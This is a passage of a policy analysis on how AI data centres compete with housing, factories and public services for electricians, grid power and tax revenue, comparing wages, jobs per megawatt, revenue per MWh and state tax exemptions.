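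The Texas Tribune cites an estimate by the electricians' union that electrical contractors receive between 45% and 70% of a data centre's construction budget, some of which pays for equipment. About 71,000 electricians work in Texas, or 2.3 for every thousand residents. At that rate, a metropolitan area of 180,000 people, roughly the size of Abilene's, would have about 400. If a site there needed 2,000 workers and half were electricians, it would need two and a half times that number.

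Nationally, data centres would take a much larger share of electricians' work than of construction spending. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, expects them to account for only 4.5% of all American construction spending in 2030. Homes make up a little over two-fifths of that spending, so data centres would be about 8% of the rest. If electrical contractors receive 55% of a data centre's budget and, say, 12% of the budget for other non-residential projects, data centres would account for nearly 30% of non-residential electrical work.

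### Higher pay and slower building

The very large data centre campus that OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe are building in Abilene has affected local firms. Scotty Wristen, who owns a small electrical company there, told the Texas Tribune that five employees had left for the data centre, which pays $35 an hour plus overtime and expenses, compared with $20 at his firm. Gene Lantrip, a local builder, said houses now take two months longer to finish.

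In the 12 American states with the most data centre construction, weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists grew by nearly 7% a year between early 2024 and early 2026, according to an analysis by the accounting firm KPMG. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*, compares this with about 4% for all industries nationwide. This is not the fairest comparison, because electricians' pay may have risen quickly everywhere.

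KPMG's other comparison, between two kinds of electrical contractor, is more useful. In the first quarter of 2026, pay was 6.7% higher than a year earlier at those that work on non-residential buildings but only 2.6% higher at those that wire homes, the widest gap since at least 2000. Workers who switch to data centres get much larger raises. Columbia Gorge News cites an estimate of 25% to 30%. A hiring platform told Fortune (2025) that the average salary on other construction projects was $62,000, so a raise of that size would be worth $15,500 to $18,600 a year.

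Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* describes an earlier study by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, which found no effect on local wages. They compared places that got a data centre with places where a developer announced one and then cancelled it, and found that home prices rose by 2% to 5%. The data end in 2024, and the wage figures cover local workers in general, so a sharp rise in electricians' pay might not show up in the average. Home prices might have risen because building slowed or because more people wanted to live there, and the study cannot separate the two.

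There is less evidence about hospitals, schools and factories. Construction Owners' *AI Data Center Boom Is Rewriting Construction Economics for Owners Nationwide* (2026) reports that they face higher bids and less predictable schedules. *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (Hansen, 2026) describes a survey of contractors that also found effects on other developments. Oxford Economics found that building costs had risen by over 7% in a year in Dallas, Baltimore and Pittsburgh, against 3.9% nationally. None of these sources gives the number of hospitals delayed, and rising material prices could explain some of the extra cost.

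Grid construction does not seem to have lost workers overall. Maleyev (2026), an economist at KPMG, finds that construction spending is now growing only for data centres and the power supply they need. A town waiting for an ordinary substation could still be at a disadvantage, because linemen cannot work on it while they are building a data centre's connection.

### Mortgage rates, retirement and immigration

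American homebuilding would have shrunk even without AI, because mortgage rates are high. Osmonbekov reports that contractors who work on houses lost 27,800 jobs in the year to November 2026, while those who work on data centres, offices and factories gained 80,600. These figures don't show that AI drew workers away from homebuilding, since electricians who lost their jobs because of high mortgage rates would also look for work on other sites.

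The possible causes should leave different traces:

| | Data centres outbid homebuilders | High mortgage rates | Fewer workers available | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in homebuilding | Fall | Fall | Fall | Down 27,800 |
| Builders who report shortages | More | Fewer | More | Up from 42% to 47% |
| Pay for residential electrical work | Rises quickly | Rises slowly | Uncertain | Up 2.6% |

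A smaller workforce could explain why more builders report shortages even though pay is growing slowly. Neither mortgage rates nor competition from data centres can do so alone, because mortgage rates don't explain the shortages and competition doesn't fit the slow pay growth. KPMG found that American counties where immigration enforcement reduced the construction workforce between 2008 and 2013 built fewer homes. The price of comparable new homes there rose by 12% to 17% within three years, but construction wages did not increase. Pay in homebuilding may also look flat now because the most skilled workers have left and apprentices have replaced them.

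Retirement reduces the workforce further. About 20,000 American electricians leave the trade each year, and a third are between 50 and 70, according to the Texas Tribune. KTVU's *A problem hiding in plain sight is keeping Americans from buying homes* (2026) also mentions immigration policy and how few young people enter building trades. These trends began before the AI boom, but they leave fewer spare workers for it.

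All these causes together seem to have had a relatively small effect on the number of homes the country builds. NAHB's *HBI Report Reveals Economic Impact of Labor Shortages on Housing Production* (2025), from the homebuilders' association, estimates that shortages of skilled labour prevent 19,000 houses a year from being built. That is 1.4% of the 1.36 million homes that builders started in 2025. Spending on residential construction was down by 7.3% in July 2026, according to Maleyev. Ken Simonson, chief economist of a national contractors' association, told Osmonbekov that high mortgage rates and house prices mattered more than data centres.

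The shortage has grown since the homebuilders made their estimate, and a national average is a poor guide to conditions in Abilene. Still, it suggests that data centres have delayed homes near the largest sites but are not the main reason America builds too few. Repeating Bahar and Wright's comparison with data on building permits and electricians' pay from 2025 onwards would give a firmer answer.

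### When higher pay creates more workers

Suppose a region has 1,000 electricians and a data centre needs 300 of them for two years. If nobody moves in, other employers lose 30% of their electricians. If 200 come from elsewhere, local employers lose 10%, but other regions lose 200 electricians. Data centre developers often pay for travel, meals and housing to attract people from other parts of the country, so places without a data centre lose workers too.

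Training can eventually make up the difference. Apprentice electricians who start when construction of the data centre begins would qualify two or three years after it opens. They are useful before then, though Wristen says new ones make costly mistakes for the first four or five months. If other large projects follow, the region ends up with a bigger workforce and no one is short of workers for long. If the building boom stops, the new electricians face lower pay and homes become cheaper to build.

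The boom's length therefore matters as much as its size. A single data centre building takes 18 to 36 months to construct, which is too short to justify a four-year apprenticeship by itself. Young people have to believe that more work will follow, and the local moratoriums and grid delays described earlier give them reason to doubt it.

This has already happened in the market for researchers. High pay drew more students into AI, and after several years universities could hire more new doctorates even though companies were hiring more too. These hires did not replace the senior professors who had left, because a new doctorate needs another ten or fifteen years to reach that level.

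### Apprentices, visas, pay and timing

Small firms have little reason to train people whom a data centre will hire away. Wristen has responded by recruiting teenagers straight from school, but if they leave as soon as they are useful, it will have paid to train a competitor's workers. A training levy on large projects would fix this, and Britain has charged construction companies one since the 1960s. A 1 GW site costs about $14 billion, excluding computers. A 0.5% levy on that amount would raise $70 million, enough to contribute $50,000 towards training each of 1,400 apprentices.

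Texas has also made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer their licences. This is quick and cheap, but it only moves electricians between states. Immigration can increase the total number. If KPMG's findings from 2008 to 2013 also hold in reverse, admitting more building workers would lead to more homes at lower prices, with little effect on wages.

Visas matter at least as much for researchers. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* traced more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The share working in the United States fell from 46% in 2022 to 34%, while China's share rose from 27% to 41%. The report attributes the change partly to China's growing AI industry and partly to American visa restrictions. Looser visa rules would help both American universities and companies, though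 universities in China, India and Europe would lose some researchers.

Universities and public agencies cannot match what companies pay the most sought-after researchers, and probably should not try. The pay gap at the top was about $1.55 million a year in 2021, enough for a university to give 24 people a rise of $65,000, roughly the typical gap for men. Gonzalez also says it would be hard to give up a company's computing power to return to a university, so access to more chips might keep some researchers whom a modest pay rise would not.

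Part-time arrangements let professors earn a company salary and still teach. According to Simon Business School's *AI Brain Drain*, follow-up work to Gofman and Jin's study found that these arrangements harmed students' start-ups more than a complete departure did. A professor who leaves altogether frees a post for somebody else. Universities that allow shared jobs could limit how long they last and hire a replacement for the missing hours.

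Governments could reduce competition for building workers by spreading large projects over time. If two sites in the same area each need 2,000 workers for 18 months, building them together takes 4,000 workers from the local market, while building one after the other takes 2,000 for three years. The longer period of work also gives apprentices more reason to train. The second developer would object, because labour costs little compared with the income from opening early. But many sites have to wait for power anyway, so a regulator could consider the local supply of workers when it sets connection dates.

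### Why employers are harder to rank

A grid company can decide whom to connect first because it controls the substation, but electricians choose where they work. To give some employers priority, a government would have to stop people from taking better jobs or limit what those jobs paid. Britain restricted job changes during the Second World War, but few voters would accept this to get a housing estate built faster.

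Governments can rank building projects instead. Britain required licences for most construction until 1954, which let officials put homes ahead of offices when labour and materials were short. A similar system today could delay a data centre where a new hospital needed the same trades. However, workers can move elsewhere, unlike spare capacity at a local substation, so an electrician who cannot work on a data centre in Texas may go to one in Louisiana. Officials would also have to forecast the need for each trade separately, because bricklayers cannot do electricians' work.

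Ranking would also take money from workers. When data centres push up the price of labour, the extra money goes to electricians and pipefitters, whereas most of the extra money from higher electricity prices goes to the owners of power plants. An electrician who left Wristen's firm for the data centre gained $15 an hour, or about $30,000 over a full working year. Keeping that electrician on housing sites might have finished some homes sooner, but the electrician would have gone without the raise.

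## What AI gives back for the resources it uses

A data centre that takes electricians from a housing site, or 100 MW from a factory, produces something in return. To rank users, a government has to compare the benefit of supplying the next megawatt to a data centre with the benefit of supplying it to a factory, heat pumps or homes. AI's total benefits don't determine the ranking, because nobody has to choose between all AI and all factories.

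Suppose an AI company uses 100 MW for five jobs of 20 MW each, worth $50 million, $30 million, $10 million, $5 million and $1 million a year. The average value is $960,000 per megawatt, but the last job adds only $50,000 per megawatt. A factory that would produce $4 million a year from 20 MW should get the power instead of the fifth job, even though its $200,000 per megawatt is far below the AI company's average.

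What a user will pay for power can also differ from what society gains from its use. A low-income family cannot bid much for heating, but suffers badly without it. A 2013 study by London Economics for the British government and Ofgem estimated that a sudden winter power cut costs homes and small businesses about £17,000 for each MWh they lose, many times the normal price. Much of the gain from a heat pump goes to people other than its owner. If each tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of harm, the 0.6 tonnes that a heat pump avoids per MWh are worth $60 to those people, but the owner does not receive that money and so cannot bid it for power.

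### An AI company and an aluminium smelter

OpenAI had about 1.9 GW of computing capacity in 2025 and annualised revenue of more than $20 billion, according to its finance chief (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). If that capacity ran at 80% of its maximum on average, it used 13.3 TWh of electricity a year and brought in about $1,500 of revenue per MWh.

Making a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 15 MWh of electricity, so at a world price of about $3,000 a tonne, a smelter earns about $200 in revenue per MWh. American buyers pay more, mainly because of tariffs. S&P Global (2026) put the premium in January 2026 at 96.8 cents a pound, or about $2,100 a tonne. That raises the smelter's revenue to around $340 per MWh.

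| Per MWh | AI company | American smelter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $1,500 | About $200 at the world price, $340 with the premium |
| Price of power | Data centres pay over $100 | A new smelter needs $30 to $40 |

The power prices come from Molly Beerman, the finance chief of the aluminium producer Alcoa, quoted by S&P Global. She did not think Alcoa's existing smelters were competing directly with data centres, but expected any new smelter to struggle. *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access* (Plautz, 2026) reports that the owner of one Kentucky smelter has sold it to a data centre. The United States had 25 active smelters in 2000 and has four now, but most of the closures came long before the AI boom.

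Comparing revenue overstates the gap, because each business has to buy much more than power. In Epoch AI's model, a 1 GW site costs about $1,200 per MWh to own and run, so chips and buildings would use up most of the $1,500. OpenAI also has to pay its researchers, and it was still losing money in 2025.

The $1,500 is also an average. Friar's figures allow a rough estimate of the marginal value. Between 2024 and 2025, capacity grew by 1.3 GW and annualised revenue by $14 billion, or about $1,540 per additional MWh, so OpenAI's growth shows no sign of falling returns. Friar concludes that more computing would have brought in customers faster. But OpenAI also buys computing because it expects customers, and the two effects cannot be separated using these figures. *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory* (Tunguz, 2026) quotes a figure of up to $50 million per megawatt for Anthropic's revenue,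 or about $7,000 per MWh if that is a yearly rate. That figure is a peak, and Tunguz is a technology investor.

AI companies earn so much revenue that they have little reason to use less power when it becomes expensive. *The Compute Heat Rate*, a newsletter about AI and power markets, argues that AI data centres will stay on at prices that would shut every smelter. If so, smelters and other factories will make most of the cuts in power use during a shortage, whatever their output is worth to society.

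### What the comparison leaves out

Revenue per MWh leaves out the benefit to people who don't pay, including most ChatGPT users. It also counts the tariff premium as extra value, though American manufacturers are paying more for the same metal.

Power plant pollution makes little difference to the choice between these two users, because a MWh from the same grid causes the same emissions whoever buys it. Emissions matter more when one of them would use the electricity to replace fossil fuel, for example by running a heat pump.

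AI companies and aluminium producers could both claim to serve national security. Supporters of priority for AI point to competition with other countries. Aluminium is needed by the armed forces, and also for data centres and power lines. Joe Quinn, who heads a research centre on strategic materials, told S&P Global that the United States needs both industries and should build more transmission lines.

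The price of an AI service also leaves out the cost of job losses. Suppose a company replaces a clerk who earns $50,000 a year with an AI service that costs $10,000 a year. Society gains $40,000 a year if the clerk soon finds equally productive work, but loses $10,000 a year while the clerk is out of work. The AI company's revenue is the same in both cases. That revenue also doesn't reflect the risk of AI helping criminals or escaping human control, which is one of the main reasons for the Sanders bill.

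### Permanent jobs per megawatt

Data centres employ few people for the power they use. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, reports that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. One of the smaller new data centres in Virginia can draw 18 MW, about as much as a mid-sized car plant.

| Site or industry | Power | Permanent jobs | Jobs per MW |
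|---|---|---|---|
| Google campus, Kansas City | 500 MW | 200 | 0.4 |
| New aluminium smelter | 1,000 MW | 1,000 | 1 |
| Data centres in Virginia | 5,050 MW | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Mid-sized car plant | 18 MW | 2,000 | 110 |

The figures for Google come from Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job*. Those for Virginia combine JLARC's count of jobs in 2023 with the state's estimate of capacity in 2024, which the campaign group Food & Water Watch cites. The staff numbers for the smelter and the car plant are assumed round figures, but no reasonable change to them would bring data centres close to the car plant in jobs per megawatt. The most automated data-centre campuses have 0.25 to 0.4 operators per megawatt, according to Latitude Media.

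In *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, Pitcock (2026), an Oracle executive, claims that AI sites typically employ more than a thousand people once they are running. At a 1 GW site, that would be only about one job per megawatt. Revelio Labs' *Not All Data Centers Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that data centres renting space to many tenants have more than ten times as many workers per square foot as those that Amazon or Google builds for itself.

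Data centres also create some jobs outside their own buildings. According to Brookings, Bahar and Wright's study implies that a typical county gains 100 to 200 extra local jobs when it gets a data centre. Simpler comparisons give higher figures because data centres tend to go to counties that were already growing quickly.

Construction employs far more people than operation does, but only for a short time. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* uses a figure of about five person-years of work per megawatt, or 5,000 person-years for a 1 GW site. A permanent staff of 400 would take more than 12 years to do as much work. JLARC estimates that the industry supports 74,000 jobs in Virginia, 59,000 of them from construction. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a policy brief from George Mason University's CARE, describes how supporters quote the total and opponents quote the 50 workers per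 building. Both numbers are accurate, but most of the jobs in the total last only as long as companies keep building.

The evidence therefore supports British Columbia's view that data centres bring few local jobs for the power they use, though a host community can still benefit if it taxes them.

### Tax receipts and tax breaks

JLARC found that Loudoun County, Virginia, gets 31% of its local tax revenue from data centres, which put little pressure on its schools and roads. In East Wenatchee, Washington State, data centres added so much to the tax base that the property tax rate on one parcel fell from $9.82 per $1,000 of value in 2023 to $7.82 in 2025, according to the Washington Department of Revenue (2025).

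Many states give up some of the tax revenue from data centres by exempting servers from sales tax. A 1 GW site contains about $30 billion of computing hardware, so a 6% tax would raise $1.8 billion, and more each time the owner replaced the chips. When Texas created its exemption in 2013, it expected to lose at most $14 million in a two-year budget, but it now projects a loss of more than $3 billion for 2028 and 2029 (Gainey, 2026, *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits*). Texas had audited 20 of the 138 qualifying data centres by July 2026 and found six breaking the rules (Cobler, 2026, *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*).

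An exemption pays for itself only if it attracts enough data centres that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) expects investments from two financial years to produce $5.3 billion in state and local tax over five years, compared with $3.2 billion of exempted sales tax. It assumes that only 10% of the investment would have come anyway. On that assumption, Virginia really loses only a tenth of the exempted tax, or $0.3 billion, and gains $4.8 billion. If 70% would have come anyway, it loses $2.3 billion and gains $1.6 billion. The exemption breaks even if about 62% would have come anyway. (The department reports a smaller gain of $1.3 billion, because it counts the whole exemption as a cost.)

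The 10% figure comes from a 2019 JLARC study. Researchers at the University of Georgia used it for Georgia in 2022, but *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025) replaced it with an estimate based on data centres in all 50 states. Justice and Shepherd found that 70% of Georgia's data centres would have come without the exemption, partly because neighbouring states now offer similar ones.

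*Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts, 2025) reports that Georgia gave up $474 million through its tax exemption for data centres in the 2025 financial year and got back $41.5 million in state tax from the activity the exemption attracted. Even if only 70% of the $474 million counts as a real loss, the state recovered about one dollar in eight, not counting local property taxes. The first version of the report gave more than three times as many jobs, and GPB (2026) notes that the auditors did not explain the error. The corrected numbers are exactly 30% of the originals, so the first version seems to have credited the exemption with every data centre in the state.

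Virginia's exemption also appears to support fewer jobs per dollar than it used to. In 2024 JLARC estimated that each $1 million of exempted tax added 84 jobs and $10 million to the state's economy. Scott (2026), in *JLARC*, reports that the commission's latest figures are 29 jobs and $6 million. A likely reason is that AI servers cost far more than older ones and companies buy nearly all of them outside Virginia, so each dollar of exempted tax now comes with less local construction.

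The weakest result comes from Washington State's tax exemption for urban data centres. *2026 tax preference review* (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas, 2026) found that its beneficiaries saved $42.4 million and reported 53 permanent jobs that paid a family wage, or $800,000 per job. Nobody used the exemption to build a new data centre, according to *Washington Data Center Tax Break Delivered 53 Jobs for $42 Million* (Focal News, 2026), and the governor wants to end all such exemptions.

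Defenders of exemptions look at the whole economy instead of the state budget. Justice and Shepherd estimate that each dollar of tax Georgia gives up adds $2.86 to the state's economy, compared with $1.32 if the state spent it on public services. But much of the $2.86 is pay for people who might have had other work. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* calls repealing the exemptions a mistake with "generational consequences". Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, reports that repeals could raise the cost of a project by more than 7%.

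Many states also exempt factory machinery from sales tax, so supporters of equal treatment could accept the same rule for servers. They would find it harder to defend an exemption that only data centres can use. South Dakota has barred tax exemptions for data centres, according to *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026* (Thompson and Richesin, 2026). Virginia kept its exemption but began taxing data centres' electricity at 1.1 cents per kWh in July 2026, GMU CARE reports. A 1 GW site would pay about $78 million a year, less than 1% of its costs.

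### Productivity, investment and science

Experiments have found that AI makes some workers much more productive. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer service agents and found that those with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The effect on the whole economy is smaller and harder to measure. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated from a survey in late 2024 that generative AI saved its users 5.4% of their working hours, or 1.4% of the hours of all workers. AI has improved greatly since then, but workers may spend the saved time on longer breaks, and few companies measure it.

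The use of AI has spread more widely than profits from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit. This is weak evidence that AI produces little, because competition can force companies to pass the gains to customers as lower prices.

Data centre investment has added to economic growth more visibly. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, although it was only 4% of the economy. That exaggerates AI's contribution, because the category includes ordinary software and the United States imports much of the equipment. Furman also noted that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have helped other industries grow. Investment is also a cost, and building a data centre adds to national output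 even if nobody ever uses its computers.

AI has produced impressive scientific results. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, which biologists once had to work out one at a time. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved a long-standing conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Its system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

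Such discoveries can be worth a great deal without appearing in anyone's profits. They may also need little power. If the three-day run drew 10 MW throughout, it used 720 MWh, about a ten-thousandth of what a 1 GW site uses in a year. Training the underlying model took more energy, and future discoveries may need larger models. But a government that wanted more proofs and protein structures could protect a small amount of computing for research without giving every AI data centre priority.

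### Energy savings, emissions and water

Supporters also expect AI to save energy elsewhere. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) by 2035, or 3% of the energy that final users consume worldwide. That is nearly four times the electricity the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. AI can adjust a factory's furnaces or a building's heating, for example, and help grid companies carry more power on existing lines.

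The estimate applies only if companies and governments overcome the barriers to wider use. Energy companies told the IEA that the largest barrier was a lack of digital skills. They also struggle with scattered data and old equipment that software cannot control. More data centres would not remove any of these barriers, and a program that controls a boiler needs far less computing than a chatbot. The savings are therefore a poor argument for giving data centres more power. The IEA also calculates that economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% by 2035, which might cancel the savings.

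Data centres' own emissions are small on a world scale but growing. The IEA expects them to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of emissions from electricity generation. Data centres now emit a little under 0.4 tonnes per MWh they use, which causes less than $40 of harm if each tonne causes $100. A carbon tax of $100 a tonne would raise an AI company's costs by about 3%, so it would affect which power plants supply data centres more than how much electricity they use.

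Water is mainly a local problem. About 83% of Virginia's data centres use no more water than a large office building, and the industry takes less than 0.5% of the water withdrawn in the state, according to GMU CARE, which relies on JLARC's data. A few sites use much more and can strain supplies in areas that depend on groundwater. Developers can install closed systems that reuse the same water, though these often need more electricity for cooling. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI promises such a system for a project in Georgia. South Dakota now requires a study and a limit on water use before a data centre opens.

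### Present use or future capability

Supporters and critics can agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether AI should have priority. Critics tend to judge AI by what it does now. They see a few hundred permanent jobs at a site that uses as much power as a city, and most companies reporting no effect on profit. Supporters see today's data centres as a step towards better models. Friar expects AI to move into drug discovery, energy systems and financial modelling, and wants to build the capacity first.

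It is reasonable to judge an investment in AI by its current use or by its future benefits, but the two call for different evidence. Contracts and revenue can show that a data centre has customers now. A forecast of future cures is harder to check, and it has to include future harm too, because a model that designs better medicines may also help somebody design a weapon. Similarly, critics who fear that AI will soon replace millions of workers can't easily argue that it does nothing useful.

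People also mean different things by AI. Supporters mention cancer research and critics mention fake videos, though both may run on the same chips. Video, long reasoning and agents use far more energy per request than short text answers, so the average request is a poor guide to where most of the electricity goes.

### Useful and trivial work in one building

A rule that gives priority to useful AI work and makes the rest wait would be easy to get around if it applied to a single building, because operators can move work elsewhere. Friar, for example, describes OpenAI moving work between suppliers and types of hardware to cut costs. Suppose a 100 MW data centre uses 5 MW for hospitals. If the state gives the whole site priority, the other 95 MW of work gets it too. The state could protect only the 5 MW, but if the hospitals' work used to run at another site, the operator can now use the freed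 computers there for anything.

An electricity meter records how much power the computers use, but not why. To sort the work by purpose, inspectors would have to read customers' requests, some of which contain medical records or company secrets, and they would still often guess wrong. A request for a short video might come from a surgeon preparing a lecture or a teenager making a joke. A government that decided which requests were worthwhile could also use that authority against its critics.

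Regulators could sort AI work by customer instead of by content. A hospital or university can prove that it is one, and a contract can reserve computers for it, as Britain's covenant would for public services. This would protect a small amount of clearly valuable work but would not give regulators a way to rank the rest.

Charging more for power during shortages would affect much more of the work, and nobody would have to read it. At $1,000 per MWh, a text answer that uses 0.3 Wh costs an extra 0.03 cents, while an agent's job that uses 50 Wh costs an extra 5 cents. Operators would have a reason to delay energy-intensive jobs that earn little, and the trial in Phoenix showed that software can do this without disturbing urgent ones. But operators would delay whatever pays least, so an advertising campaign could go ahead while a charity's translation work waited, unless the charity also had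 a reserved share.
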